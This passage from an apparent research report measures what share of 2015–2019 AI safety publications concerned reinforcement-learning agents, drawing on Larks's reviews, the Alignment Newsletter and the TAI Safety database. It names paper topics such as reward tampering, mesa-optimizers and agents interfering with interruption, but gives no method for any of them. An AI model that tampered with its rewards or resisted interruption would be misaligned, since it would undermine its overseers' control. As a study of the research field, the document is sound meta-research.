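About a quarter of the technical items are about RL agents. More than three quarters are about some system that pursues a reward or utility, a far higher share than any in the grants or agendas. The intervals are calculated as if each year's items were a random sample of what these groups might have published. That assumption is generous, but even with it the strict intervals for all four years overlap. The apparent rise from 2017 to 2019 comes from four extra papers.

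The shares also depend heavily on the denominator. In 2018 Larks discussed 36 items under the five headings, including policy reports, a newsletter and OpenAI's charter. Over all 36 items, the strict share is 17% and the broad share is 56%. Over all 26 items in 2019, the shares are 19% and 50%. Most of the jump in the strict share between those two years therefore comes from excluding the non-technical items, which made up a larger part of the 2019 list.

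Titles are a poor guide to which papers are about reinforcement learning. Seven of the nine titles containing "reinforcement learning" are strict items, but the keyword misses eight of the 15 strict items, including *Safely Interruptible Agents*. One hit depends on the version of the paper. Andrew Critch's 2017 paper on an AI that serves two parties appeared as both *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* and *Servant of Many Masters*, and only the first title contains the phrase.

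That paper is coded broad only, because its result concerns which policies two people sharing a robot should agree on, and it holds whether the robot finds its policy by learning or by planning. Suppose the two start with equal say in what the robot pursues, but one thinks rain has an 80% chance and the other 20%. Each is happy to let the robot favour whoever turns out to be right, because each expects to be that person. If it rains, the robot should weight their wishes 0.8 to 0.2, or four to one.

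Larks's tags differ from the codebook more than the titles do. He gave the RL tag to only one of the 14 technical items from 2019, the DeepMind paper on agents that tamper with their rewards. He tagged five others as machine-learning safety, and three of those five are strict. He described the tags as informal. A reader who searched for "RL" in the 2019 review would have put the share at 7% instead of 36%.

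### The doubtful codes

Two papers on side effects are the hardest to classify. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. On the six-square floor, breaking the vase puts every state with a whole vase permanently out of reach, so the straight route gets a larger penalty. *Conservative Agency*, by Alex Turner and colleagues at CHAI in 2019, also proposes a way to discourage irreversible damage. The agent has to consider a set of randomly generated goals alongside its own, on the theory that a broken vase will be bad for at least one of them. Both papers test their penalties on simulated agents, but a planner could use either penalty, so both papers are coded "broad only", as side effects were in *Concrete Problems*.

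Some readers would call both papers strict. Three other papers from 2018 could also be counted as strict: the one on indifference methods, which change an agent's rewards without giving it a reason to interfere, the list of specification-gaming examples, and the paper on "silly" rules. If all five are counted as strict, the strict share is 10 of 27 (37%) in 2018 and 6 of 14 (43%) in 2019, which is hardly any rise.

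MIRI's two 2017 papers on decision theory have the weakest case for inclusion in the broad share. They cover how an ideal agent should choose when others can predict its choice, and the agent may choose only once. Without these two papers, the broad share for 2017 falls from 78% to 56%.

### Five groups with different habits

| Group | Technical items | Keyword in title | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
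| MIRI | 20 | 2 | 1 (5%) | 11 (55%) |
| FHI | 12 | 3 | 6 (50%) | 12 (100%) |
| CHAI | 16 | 2 | 2 (13%) | 14 (88%) |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0 | 0 (0%) | 1 (33%) |
| DeepMind | 12 | 2 | 6 (50%) | 11 (92%) |

The differences between groups are much larger than the differences between years. If the seven strict codes at MIRI and DeepMind had been assigned at random among their 32 items, MIRI would have received at most one about 0.6% of the time. MIRI's one strict item is Vadim Kosoy's paper on a learner that hands control to a person when it might otherwise do something irreversible. MIRI's other technical item from 2019 is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems*, in which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues describe mesa-optimizers.

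CHAI has the widest gap between the two counts, with an RL share of an eighth on the strict count and seven eighths on the broad one. Most of its papers are about systems that work out what a person wants, as in cooperative IRL, and only the broad count includes inferring a reward as part of RL.

FHI's figure of 50% is less reliable than DeepMind's. Three of FHI's six strict papers are from 2016, and two of those are Stuart Armstrong's papers on interrupting agents.

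Group totals also depend on how joint papers are credited. Larks assigned each one to a single group and noted the others involved. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, on agents that learn to predict one another, counts toward MIRI's total, though its lead author, Jan Leike, was at the Australian National University and then moved to DeepMind and FHI. *Risks from Learned Optimization* is also listed under MIRI but had authors from FHI and OpenAI. If Larks had filed it under either of those groups, MIRI's strict share for 2019 would have been 100%, based on one paper.

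### How the total can rise when no group changes

Suppose one group publishes ten papers a year on logic and another publishes ten on agents, four of which are strict. The strict share of the 20 papers is 20%. If the logic group publishes only two papers the next year, a composition effect raises the share to 4 of 12, or 33%, although nobody has changed topic.

MIRI's technical items in the count fell from nine in 2016 to six in 2017, three in 2018 and two in 2019. In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. Larks concluded that MIRI had published essentially nothing that year, apart from a few posts.

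The policy can't explain the whole decline. MIRI had already gone from nine items to six in 2017, partly because its researchers were posting unfinished results on a forum, and Larks did not credit those until they became papers. He also listed less flattering reasons why MIRI might not be publishing, such as having nothing publishable. For 2019, MIRI reported slower progress than it had expected.

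The size of the effect can be estimated by holding each side's habits fixed. Over the four years, 5% of MIRI's items are strict, against 14 of 43 (33%) for the other four groups. If w is MIRI's part of the year's items, the expected strict share is

0.05w + 0.33(1 − w).

In 2016 MIRI had nine of the 13 items, so w is 0.69 and the expected share is 13%. In 2019 it had two of 14, so w is 0.14 and the expected share is 29%. The fall in w would therefore raise the expected share by about 15 points. The actual share rose 13 points, from 23% to 36%, so the composition effect is enough to account for the whole rise.

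Outside MIRI there is no upward trend. The strict counts for the other groups are 3 of 4 in 2016, 1 of 3 in 2017, 6 of 24 in 2018 and 4 of 12 in 2019. The broad share outside MIRI was already 100% in 2016 and 2017, so it could not rise further.

Replacing MIRI's output in the later years with its 2016 output gives a similar result. If MIRI had matched its 2016 output in 2019, with nine technical items (none strict, five broad) instead of two, the strict share for 2019 would have been 4 of 21 (19%) and the broad share 17 of 21 (81%).

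Nobody outside MIRI knows whether its unpublished work resembled its published work. If MIRI produced seven further results in 2019 and kept them private, the strict share of all 21 results could range from 24%, if none of the seven were about RL agents, to 57%, if all of them were. General support grants create the same kind of range in the grant data.

Larks reports that MIRI's spending grew from about $1.75 million in 2016 to $6 million in 2019. CHAI spent $2 million in 2019 but had five technical items to MIRI's two. A share based on publications therefore gives MIRI less weight than CHAI, even though MIRI spent more.

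The reviews' coverage also changed. OpenAI and DeepMind had no full sections until 2018, in part because they were already well funded and Larks wrote for small donors. The 2017 review lists their joint human-preferences paper under work by other parties, though Larks calls it possibly his favourite of the year. FHI asked to be left out that year, and he noted only two of its pieces, one of them technical.

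Counting only MIRI, FHI and CHAI removes the effect of the laboratories' late entry and gives strict shares of 23%, 11%, 13% and 30% for the four years. Most of the increase between 2017 and 2018 disappears, because it came from DeepMind's eight items. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI also said it expected to reduce its conventional publishing, so later counts of this kind may miss work from a second group.

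### What Shah left out

Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* covers public work from 2019 with some from 2018. In the preamble, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* names four relevant areas that it barely touches:

- interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model;
- uncertainty estimation, getting a system to report how unsure it is;
- adversarial examples;
- assured autonomy, which seeks guarantees that vehicles and robots will behave safely.

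Shah's main reason is that he hadn't been following these fields and could not have summarised them well. He doesn't call them irrelevant. He also favoured articles with a conceptual insight over those that mainly improve a score. This preference could raise or lower the RL share, since it removes some deep RL papers along with many others.

Leaving out fields with little RL raises RL's share. If the omitted fields contain r papers for each paper covered, and none of those papers is about RL agents, the omission multiplies the share by 1 + r, though r is hard to choose.

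Larks's 2018 review gives a low estimate of the omission's effect. Of the 27 technical items counted for that year, one is in the omitted fields: CHAI's paper on reconstructing a model from explanations of its output. Without it, the strict share is 6 of 26 (23%). His list of sources has another 15 titles in these fields, six on adversarial examples and three on each of the other areas. Two of them, one on uncertainty estimates and one on interpretability, name RL in their titles and count as strict here. Including the 15 titles and the CHAI paper gives a strict share of 8 of 42 (19%). The broad share falls further, from 77% to 57%, even with two papers on robot planning added to its numerator. On this estimate, the omission raises the strict share by about a fifth.

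Toner and Acharya's clusters give a much higher estimate of the omission. They contain about 1.5 papers on robustness for every paper on reward learning, which would cut a strict share of 23% to about 9%, even without counting interpretability. The clusters also extend beyond 2019 and include many papers with no safety motive. The low estimate is based on work that a safety reviewer noticed, and the high one on nearly everything published. The high estimate suits readers who count ordinary adversarial-image papers as safety research.

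The choice of subjects partly follows Shah's training. In the talk based on the review, Shah described his own research as deep RL in environments that involve humans, though he said he would survey a broad range of work instead of his personal interests. He also co-wrote five of the 16 CHAI items counted above. An equally fair review by a specialist in adversarial examples would probably have had a lower RL share.

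### A survey arranged by problem

In May 2018, Everitt and colleagues published a survey of safety research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly a person's range of abilities. It lists the safety problems people had identified and reviews recent research on solving them. It also covers how to think about AGI, when it might arrive and what would happen afterwards.

This design avoids the composition effect in one respect, because the survey is organized by problem and a group that stops publishing doesn't remove its problem from the list. But a single survey can't show a trend, since it pools older and newer work up to its closing date. Its wider scope also lowers any RL share calculated from its full reference list, because AGI forecasts are rarely about an RL agent. A fair comparison with Larks would use only the part on safety problems.

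The survey also came from the Australian National University, where there was a strong interest in reward. Larks's 2018 section on the university discusses three items: the survey itself, a paper by Tom Everitt and others on RL with a corrupted reward signal, and a design by Michael Cohen and colleagues for an agent based on AIXI. AIXI is a theoretical agent that maximises reward in any environment it can model, and nobody could build it in full. The survey's lead author moved to DeepMind that year, where he worked on the reward-modelling agenda and then on the reward-tampering paper. Larks thought the survey was mainly valuable for its one-sentence descriptions of many papers, and noted that it did not engage with their arguments in depth.

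### One community's record, or its taste

The main strength of these reviews is that they cover work no academic index would find. Besides conference papers, Larks read blog posts, forum sequences and unpublished reports, and much of MIRI's output existed only in those forms. He wrote within weeks of each year's end, so the later success of language models could not influence his choices. He sent drafts to most of the organisations, and some corrected him in public. The director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, at Cambridge, replied to the 2018 review with 14 further publications, though most were about subjects such as biodiversity and would not have changed a count of AI papers. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, a reader's response, credits him with evaluating a large fraction of that year's alignment research.

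His grades also give some evidence that he did not favour RL. He gave the verdict "excellent paper" to ten of the 41 technical items in the count from 2018 and 2019. Two of the ten (20%) are strict and eight (80%) are broad, compared with 27% and 80% of all 41.

Selection is a bigger problem than grading. In 2016 Larks asked of each paper whether researchers with no concern for safety would have written it anyway, and he valued MIRI highly because he thought nobody else would have done its work. This test counts against conventional deep RL, where an ordinary laboratory could easily have produced the same result. In 2017 he gave little credit to work that improves safety only locally, because he thought it probably speeds up unsafe AI, and he chose not to name the papers.

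When a reader asked why Larks's 2018 review left out *Distill*, an online journal known for its work on interpretability, he answered that he had no principled reason, that it wasn't really his field and that he had run out of time. Shah gave much the same reason for his omissions. Larks also used Shah's newsletter to find papers, so their agreement about what belonged to the field is weaker evidence than it would be if the reviews were independent.

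In the 2017 review, Larks welcomed about 95 papers that addressed the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* but discussed only a few of them. The count for that year has nine technical items, one of them strict. Adding the 95 would put the strict share anywhere between 1% and 92%, depending on how many were about RL agents. The review's paragraphs on individual organisations can't narrow that range.

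## Curated paper databases

The two main databases of safety papers from these years are the archive of Rohin Shah's newsletter and a bibliography released in December 2020. Both have far more entries than Larks's reviews, so they should give steadier shares, but neither has a label that picks out safety work on RL agents. Both also overlap heavily with the sources already counted. For example, Larks found some of his papers through the newsletter, and the newsletter covered his 2019 review.

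### The Alignment Newsletter

The Alignment Newsletter began as weekly emails that Shah wrote for his colleagues at CHAI. The first public issue came out on 9 April 2018. A year later, in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), he suggested that readers think of him mainly as the keeper of a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers, with the weekly email as a list of changes to it. The public spreadsheet holds everything the newsletter has covered and a few other papers, and many entries include a summary and Shah's opinion.

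The newsletter had 889 subscribers by then. Shah estimated that only 100 to 200 of them could be technical safety or policy researchers, even if most of the field had signed up.

Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018) covers only the last 21 of the 60 months from 2015 to 2019. Shah wrote that its spreadsheet had no content from before 2018, so it omits *Concrete Problems*, *Safely Interruptible Agents* and the human-preferences paper. The newsletter was also weekly only at first. Its index lists 52 issues from the first year and about 26 from the rest of 2019, or roughly two every three weeks.

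The people summarising papers for the spreadsheet also changed. In the autumn of 2018, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks started writing summaries, with Hendrycks covering robustness and uncertainty. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), eight people were summarising papers by September 2019. A robustness specialist adds papers that are rarely about RL agents, so the spreadsheet's RL share could fall when one joins, even if researchers have not changed what they work on.

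### The trap in the category labels

Each entry in the spreadsheet has a category, but counting the entries labelled "Reinforcement learning" would probably give a misleading RL share. The categories seem to sort alignment work by its purpose, such as learning human intent or preventing bad behaviour. The "Reinforcement learning" label seems to be mainly for general progress in training agents, whether or not it has anything to do with safety.

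Two issues from late 2019 show the difference between RL capabilities research and safety research on RL agents. The title of issue 75 describes solving Atari games and Go with learned models, which is RL research aimed at making agents more capable. The title of issue 73 describes finding catastrophic failures by learning how agents tend to break, which is safety work on RL agents. Under the apparent scheme, only the Atari and Go work would get the RL label.

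Other collections can lead to the opposite mistake. Gwern Branwen's website puts its "AI safety" tag inside a section on reinforcement learning, although the tag includes papers on deceptive language models and a survey of AI researchers about the future. Classifying papers by section would therefore count all of AI safety as RL.

### A count from 25 issue titles

From issue 54 onwards, each issue's title names its main topic or topics. Issues 54 to 78 run from about May to December 2019, and their 25 titles name 28 topics. The codes below are original and come from one reading of the titles, using the same codebook as before. A topic that matches a paper already counted keeps its earlier code.

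| Code | Topics, with issue numbers |
|---|---|
| Strict | Deep RL with an uncertain reward (64); environments for studying inner alignment failures (67); reward tampering (71); how agents tend to break (73); a benchmark for safe exploration (76) |
| Broad only | Boxing a finite-horizon system (54); attainable utility (68); Stuart Russell's book (69); agents that help people who are still learning their own preferences (70); power and instrumental convergence (78) |
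| Neither | Robustness as a priority (57); mesa-optimisation (58); adversarial examples (62); two kinds of robustness (66); research priorities (72); the parts of beneficial AI (74); dataset size and robustness (76) |
| Not technical | Regulatory markets (55); arguments for AI risk (59); policy and governance (61); a MIRI employee's thoughts (75); the charity comparison (78) |
| General AI research | Experiments and hypotheses (56); Minecraft assistants (60); routes to general intelligence (63); skills learned from watching people play (65); Atari and Go (75); double descent (77) |

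Seventeen of the 28 topics are technical safety work. Their strict share is 5 of 17 (29%; 95% interval 13–53%) and their broad share is 10 of 17 (59%; 36–78%). The technical items in Larks's 2018 and 2019 reviews together have a strict share of 27% and a broad share of 80%. The strict shares are close, but the newsletter's interval is too wide for this to mean much. The newsletter's broad share is lower because its titles include several overviews of robustness and research priorities.

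A few codes are doubtful. Inner alignment failures occur when a trained system ends up with a different goal from the one it was trained on, and the title of issue 67 doesn't specify what kind of system. Moving it to "broad only" lowers the strict share to 4 of 17 (24%). The finite-horizon system in issue 54 could be an RL agent, and counting it as one raises the share to 6 of 17 (35%). The work on Minecraft assistants and on skills learned from play could count as safety work on learning what people want, and adding both to the denominator makes the strict share 5 of 19 (26%).

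The phrase "reinforcement learning" doesn't appear in any of the 25 titles, and only issue 64 contains the abbreviation "RL", so a keyword count is useless here. If the "Reinforcement learning" category works as it seems to, a count by label would do no better. It would pick out the Atari and Go item, 1 of 28 topics (4%), and miss all five strict topics identified by reading.

Titles are also a weak sample because an issue covers more than its title mentions, and titles are written to get people to open an email. The first 53 issues have only numbers, some with dates, so the sample includes nothing from 2018. It is mostly useful for checking the labels, since anyone who counted the whole spreadsheet would still have to read the entries.

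### How Shah chose

Shah's own work in deep RL probably biased the newsletter towards RL. He also admitted that he often left out good work on agent foundations, the kind MIRI did, because he found it hard to understand. Hardly any of that work counts towards the strict share, so leaving it out raises that share.

He found papers informally, through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and a paper-recommendation site. By April 2019 the site was "basically not working any more" for him, and Twitter had got worse. He thought that if these sources failed, he might summarise academic papers that interested him instead of very recent ones. His own interests could therefore have shaped the coverage of 2019 more than that of 2018.

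The newsletter also became more selective at some point after its first anniversary. According to an AI-generated abstract of Shah's *Alignment newsletter three year retrospective* (2021), he covered fewer articles per issue and chose those that fitted his own understanding of alignment. Some of this change may have happened in the last nine months of 2019, and some could have come later.

Shah thought nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, and he had a related worry that they might all become too confident in a belief because it had appeared there. He was not very worried, since each issue covered so much. The effect is a bigger problem for measuring the field, because the people who later decided which papers counted as alignment research had often been reading his selection for years.

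### The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database

The other collection is about the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. Riedel and Deibel, in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, released it in December 2020 to help donors assess organisations and to give later projects a base. It has two parts:

- the roughly 360 items mentioned earlier, which 17 organisations produced in traditional formats such as journal articles, conference papers and preprints. Riedel and Deibel tried to make this part complete;
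- about 570 others, including blog posts, work from before 2016 and work from other organisations, where they made no such attempt.

Riedel and Deibel's main test was to exclude a paper if somebody would probably have written it without any concern about the safety of transformative AI (TAI). Papers did not have to mention TAI to be included. Larks had asked almost the same question of papers in 2016. Riedel and Deibel adopted the test partly to avoid including every paper on adversarial examples. They also required papers to have some substance on safety and to be aimed at researchers, but set a very low bar for quality. They generally excluded work on the safety of self-driving cars and included work on the foundations of decision theory.

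This test has a large effect on the denominator. In a comment on *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel called Hendrycks's papers "very borderline". He added them for the time being, along with papers by Wong and Cohen, but expected the next review to remove them because their motivation was too near-term. Hendrycks was one of the newsletter's summarisers, so a robustness paper could appear in its spreadsheet but fail Riedel and Deibel's test, which would make the database's RL share higher than the spreadsheet's.

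Another commenter argued that a verification paper would have passed if MIRI had written it. The maintainers thought that was possible, because MIRI would have made its motive clearer by explaining the paper's connection to transformative AI. The effect on RL's share is hard to predict, because an ordinary university paper on safe exploration has the same disadvantage as one on robustness.

### What share the database can give

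The library has no tag for reinforcement learning (RL). Its main tags separate technical from "meta" safety work (forecasting, governance and strategy), mark papers that failed the test or were borderline, and identify organisations. Measuring the RL share therefore requires reading the entries or searching their text.

*TAI safety research*, a dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is almost certainly a small part of Riedel and Deibel's library, because its fields closely match the library's. It has 50 entries, each marked as safety research or not. Of the first 49, 26 (53%) are marked as safety research. Riedel and Deibel wrote that they classified more than 1,500 papers, of which about 930, or at most 62%, qualified. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the sample could be close to a random draw.

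At least seven of the 49 entries have "reinforcement learning" in the title or abstract, but only three of them are marked as safety research. The other four are about controlling simulated robots from images, a faster way to train such robots, agents that compete with one another, and how people learn to plan ahead. The library includes these papers because Riedel and Deibel imported whole bibliographies and then tagged the items that did not qualify. A search of the full library that ignored the tags would count many ordinary RL papers, as would a count of the newsletter's RL label.

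Fourteen of the safety entries date from 2015–2019, and nine of these are technical. The division into technical and other work and the codes below were made for this report, based on titles and abstracts.

| Entry | Keyword | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vingean Reflection* (2015) | No | No | No |
| *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Backup utility functions as a fail-safe AI technique* (2016) | No | No | Yes |
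| *Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (2018) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* (2018) | No | No | No |
| *A general model of safety-oriented AI development* (2018) | No | No | No |
| *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) | No | No | Yes |
| *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2019) | Yes | No? | Yes |
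| *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) | No | No | No |

The keyword share is 3 of 9 (33%; 12–65%), the strict share is 2 of 9 (22%; 6–55%) and the broad share is 5 of 9 (56%; 27–81%). These intervals are so wide that they exclude only extreme values. For example, the strict share of the database's technical work is unlikely to be 60%, but 10% and 40% are both quite possible.

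The paper on directed policy gradients is an example of a strict item in the database. It is about letting a person override an RL agent before the agent does something undesirable in an environment it shares with people. The paper could plausibly have come from a robotics group with no interest in transformative AI, but it still qualified. The line is hard to draw. Two papers from 2020 are about how a robot or other learner can infer a reward from people, one through demonstrations and the other through real-time corrections, but only the one on demonstrations is marked as safety research.

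### Years and organisations

The complete part of Riedel and Deibel's database starts in 2016, so it can't be used to calculate a share for 2015. They explained that organisations often lacked full records of older work. For 2019 they counted 73 technical papers in traditional formats from the safety organisations and 92 from all organisations. They also gave a figure of 125 involving web content, but their wording leaves it unclear whether this counts papers and web items together or web items alone.

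Larks's 2019 review has 14 technical items from his five main groups, at most a fifth of the 73 that Riedel and Deibel accepted as safety-motivated. If Larks tended to choose or avoid work on RL agents, the RL share of the larger list could be quite different.

Years in the database don't match the years in Larks's reviews either. Riedel and Deibel dated a preprint by its first appearance but changed the date once a journal or conference published it. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the MIRI decision theory paper counted under 2017 in the previous section, moved to 2020, outside the period. The DeepMind paper on relative reachability moved from 2018 to 2019. Because a year can lose papers long after it ends, two people who download the library at different times could get different shares for 2019 even if they coded every paper the same way.

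Riedel and Deibel named CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors of technical papers. MIRI's absence from that list fits its fall in Larks's reviews and would tend to raise the strict share. Riedel and Deibel split credit for a joint paper equally among the organisations involved, whereas Larks gave each paper to one group.

Splitting credit for joint papers can change a small group's share. Larks's 2019 review lists two technical items for MIRI, a paper on delegation that counts as strict and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which does not, so MIRI's strict share is 1 of 2, or 50%. If credit for *Risks from Learned Optimization* were split equally among MIRI, FHI and OpenAI, MIRI would have 1⅓ papers and a strict share of 1 / 1⅓ = 75%.

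Riedel and Deibel did not compare organisations over time, because an unexplained drop in technical papers made them distrust their data. Safety organisations produced 73 technical papers in 2019 and 50 in 2020, while their work on strategy and governance did not fall. Riedel and Deibel considered the pandemic, slow reporting by organisations and a move to blog posts, but found none of these explanations convincing. They advised readers to trust the 2020 figures least, so the problem affects 2016–2019 less.

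### How much the lists share

When the database came out, Shah wrote that Riedel and Deibel offered a different view of the field from the one he usually saw. That is true of their analysis, which is mostly about organisations, formats and citations, but much less true of the papers in the database. Their sources include Shah's spreadsheet, Larks's reviews, Krakovna's list of safety resources, the survey by Everitt and colleagues, and two of the six agendas counted earlier, those of Soares and Fallenstein and of Russell and colleagues. They also thanked Larks for his feedback.

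*AI Safety Papers* (2021), a website written mostly by Ozzie Gooen, made Riedel and Deibel's data easier to search and showed the newsletter's summaries beside the papers. Its data stopped in December 2020. Shah believed that it included every newsletter article up to some date. If he was right, a strict share calculated from the database is partly a strict share calculated from the newsletter, with the general AI papers removed.

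Even in the small sample of titles, four of the 17 technical topics appear to refer to papers that Larks also reviewed in 2019: mesa-optimisation, reward tampering, the ways agents tend to break, and agents that help people who are still learning their own preferences. Two of these four are among the newsletter sample's five strict topics.

Suppose the newsletter has 100 technical papers, 30 of them strict, and a database includes all 100 and adds 50 others, five of them strict. Only the 50 additions are new evidence, and their strict share is 10%. The database's overall strict share is 23% (35 of 150), which appears to support the newsletter's 30% reasonably well only because it counts the newsletter's papers again. A fair comparison would exclude every paper that appears in the newsletter or in Larks's reviews and code the rest. The remaining papers would still not be a random sample, because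 Shah and Larks had missed them or decided against them.

Copying between lists also distorts estimates of the field's size. If two people list papers independently, we can estimate how much each missed from the number of papers they share. Say one list has 100 papers, the other has 80, and 40 are on both. The shorter list has 40% of the papers on the longer one, so it probably has about 40% of all papers, and the field has about 80 / 0.4 = 200. If the second person then copies another 30 papers from the first list, the second list grows to 110 papers and the overlap to 70, and the estimate falls to 110 / 0.7 ≈ 157. Copying makes the field look smaller and both lists look more complete than they are. With Riedel and Deibel's sources, the estimate would be too low by an unknown amount.

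*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a newer and larger database that one newcomer to the field built with a language model. Its papers start in 2020, so it can't supply the missing check for 2015 to 2019.

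## Bibliometric studies, and RL's share of machine learning as a whole

Larks's reviews and the curated databases depend on what a few people chose to read. Bibliometric studies use programs to search large collections of documents and count the matches, so they find papers that no safety reviewer noticed, though someone still has to choose the collection and search terms. Four of them cover at least some safety work from 2015 to 2019. None gives the share of that work that was about RL agents, but their details narrow the range of possible shares and help explain why estimates differ.

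### Separating systems from methods

*AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) came closest to measuring how safety researchers divided their attention among kinds of AI. Four of its five authors had written the 2019 paper that reported concern about a dominant RL paradigm. An FLI grant partly funded two of them, and it appears to be from the 2018 round, judging by its number, RFP2-152.

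They split the vague word "paradigm" into artefacts, which are kinds of system such as an agent or a classifier, and techniques, which are methods of building or running a system, such as deep learning or RL. Some safety problems arise only for certain combinations of the two. For example, people struggle to see why a classifier gave its answer if it is a deep neural network, but not if it is a small decision tree, which applies a short series of tests to the input.

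The codebook's object and method fields make a similar split, but an "RL agent" needs a particular artefact and a particular technique.

| | RL | Another technique |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A cleaning robot that learns its route by trial and error | A cleaning robot that has the full table of transitions and plans its route |
| Another artefact | A language model tuned by RL, as in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments | An image classifier trained on labelled examples |

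The strict count covers only papers that both use RL and are about agents, which are in the top left cell. A count of RL papers covers the whole left column, and a count of agent papers covers the whole top row. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues counted techniques and artefacts separately, so even exact figures for both would give only a range for the strict share. If 20% of safety papers used RL and 40% were about agents, the strict share could be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

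They built their list of 14 technique categories from the keywords in two earlier bibliometric studies. One category is "Reinforcement learning & MDPs", with Q-learning, deep RL and inverse RL as examples. This category is wider than the strict count because it includes inverse RL, but narrower than the broad count because planning has its own category, as do multi-agent systems and game theory.

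To make the list of ten artefacts, researchers from several disciplines each proposed kinds of system, then revised their proposals together until they converged. They defined an agent as a system that acts in a virtual or physical environment and perceives "observations and possibly rewards" from it. Their examples include a self-driving car and a robotic cleaner. The other artefacts include estimators, such as face-recognition systems; extractors, such as expert systems and search engines; and creators, such as networks that generate images of faces.

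### Safety papers in AI Topics

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used about 111,000 documents from 1970 to 2017, taken from AI Topics, an archive that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) fills automatically with news, blog posts and papers. About 11,000 of the documents were research and the rest were mostly media. The researchers kept those that matched any of more than 100 safety terms, which left about 21,000, including about 1,500 research papers.

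Those 1,500 papers are about 14% of the research documents. In the LessWrong count of 2019 conference papers, safety papers made up 0.3%. Most of the gap must come from different definitions of safety. The AI Topics terms covered privacy, accountability, plagiarism and military drones as well as misaligned agents.

The choice of sources probably matters even more for RL. The research documents come from 11 sources, including AAAI's own conferences, the AI section of the preprint server arXiv, *Nature*, and magazines such as *New Scientist*. The three main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, are not among them, so their deep RL papers could be included only if they also appeared in a listed source such as arXiv.

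The reported shares are shares of technique matches, not of papers. A program searched titles, abstracts and metadata for each technique's terms, and one paper could match several techniques. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues then scaled the results so that all the techniques in a period sum to 100%. If ten papers all mention neural networks and three of them also mention RL and Bayesian methods, RL is in 30% of the papers but makes up 3 of the 16 matches, or 19%. A strict or keyword share from the earlier sections would therefore look higher than an AI Topics share of the same papers.

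Hernández-Orallo and colleagues drew RL's share as a band in a plot and gave no figure for it in any year. They did give figures for the largest categories:

| | All AI research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge representation and reasoning (the approach behind expert systems) | About 50%, mid-1970s to mid-1990s | About 60% in the 1990s |
| Extractors | About 50% in the late 1980s | More than 75% in the early 1990s |
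| Agents | Rose to prominence in the late 1990s | Peaked in the early 2000s |

By the end of the period, estimators, agents, optimisers, extractors and creators accounted for about 90% of artefact mentions in research as a whole. The extremes in the safety column may partly be noise, because 1,500 papers over 48 years average about 31 a year, and the early years probably had far fewer.

The only numerical upper limit on RL's share comes from the media documents. Neural networks and general machine learning made up more than 75% of the technique mentions in the media documents in 2016 and 2017, so RL and 11 other techniques together made up less than 25%. The plots for the media's safety documents look almost the same. This limit covers only journalism and is too high to be much help.

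### What "heavily weighted" refers to

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues concluded in 2020 that safety research "is heavily weighted towards certain research paradigms". They meant that safety researchers concentrated on whichever techniques and artefacts had dominated AI roughly five years earlier, and neglected the rest. They did not mean RL specifically, though their 2019 paper might give that impression. Expert systems, planning and agents all show the delay.

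Contrary to what their earlier paper implied, they "did not find much mention of safety issues in relation to reinforcement learning overall" and called for more work on it. They had sorted safety problems into 22 groups and counted the research papers from 2010 to 2018 that mentioned both a problem and a technique. RL had no link to safe exploration and side effects, and only a very weak one to what they called problem shift, which includes distributional shift. Scalable supervision and value alignment, however, were linked only to RL. Agents were linked to a wider range of safety problems than any other artefact.

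The lack of a link to safe exploration is hard to believe, because safe exploration is the only problem in *Concrete Problems* whose definition mentions RL agents, and a survey of safe RL had appeared in 2015. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggested that AI Topics might not cover the venues that publish such work. The search terms could also be the cause. The printed examples for this group are "negative side effects", "unsafe exploration" and "uncontrolled impact". A paper that used only "safe exploration" would match none of these, though the full list may have included that phrase.

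The 2020 result is weak evidence that RL was rare in safety work. It is better evidence that agents were common, because the agent links appeared even in a corpus that handled RL badly. This fits Kenton and colleagues' later account.

The five-year delay doesn't seem to fit deep RL. Deep RL agents had only recently learned to play Atari games in 2015, and by the end of 2016 *Safely Interruptible Agents* and *Concrete Problems* had both appeared. The delay comes from older waves, when fewer people worked on safety and most of them published in different places. RL may also be a special case, since some of the people working on safety in 2016 were at laboratories developing deep RL.

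Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also noted that the first formal definitions after a paper's introduction usually identify the kind of system and the technique. This would help anyone coding papers by hand. A paper that begins by defining an MDP is probably about a decision-maker, while one that begins with a distribution over labelled examples is probably about a predictor.

### Why RL is missing from a list of 11 techniques

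Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019. They adjusted each query until about 90% of a sample of its results was relevant, which they called 90% purity. Purity measures false hits but not missed papers, so a narrow query can be very pure and still miss many relevant papers.

They then ranked tools and techniques by how often they appeared as article keywords. RL is not among the 11 on the list:

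| Technique | Articles |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | 3,052 |
| Classification | 2,089 |
| Deep learning | 1,910 |
| Forecasting | 1,289 |
| Feature extraction | 1,112 |
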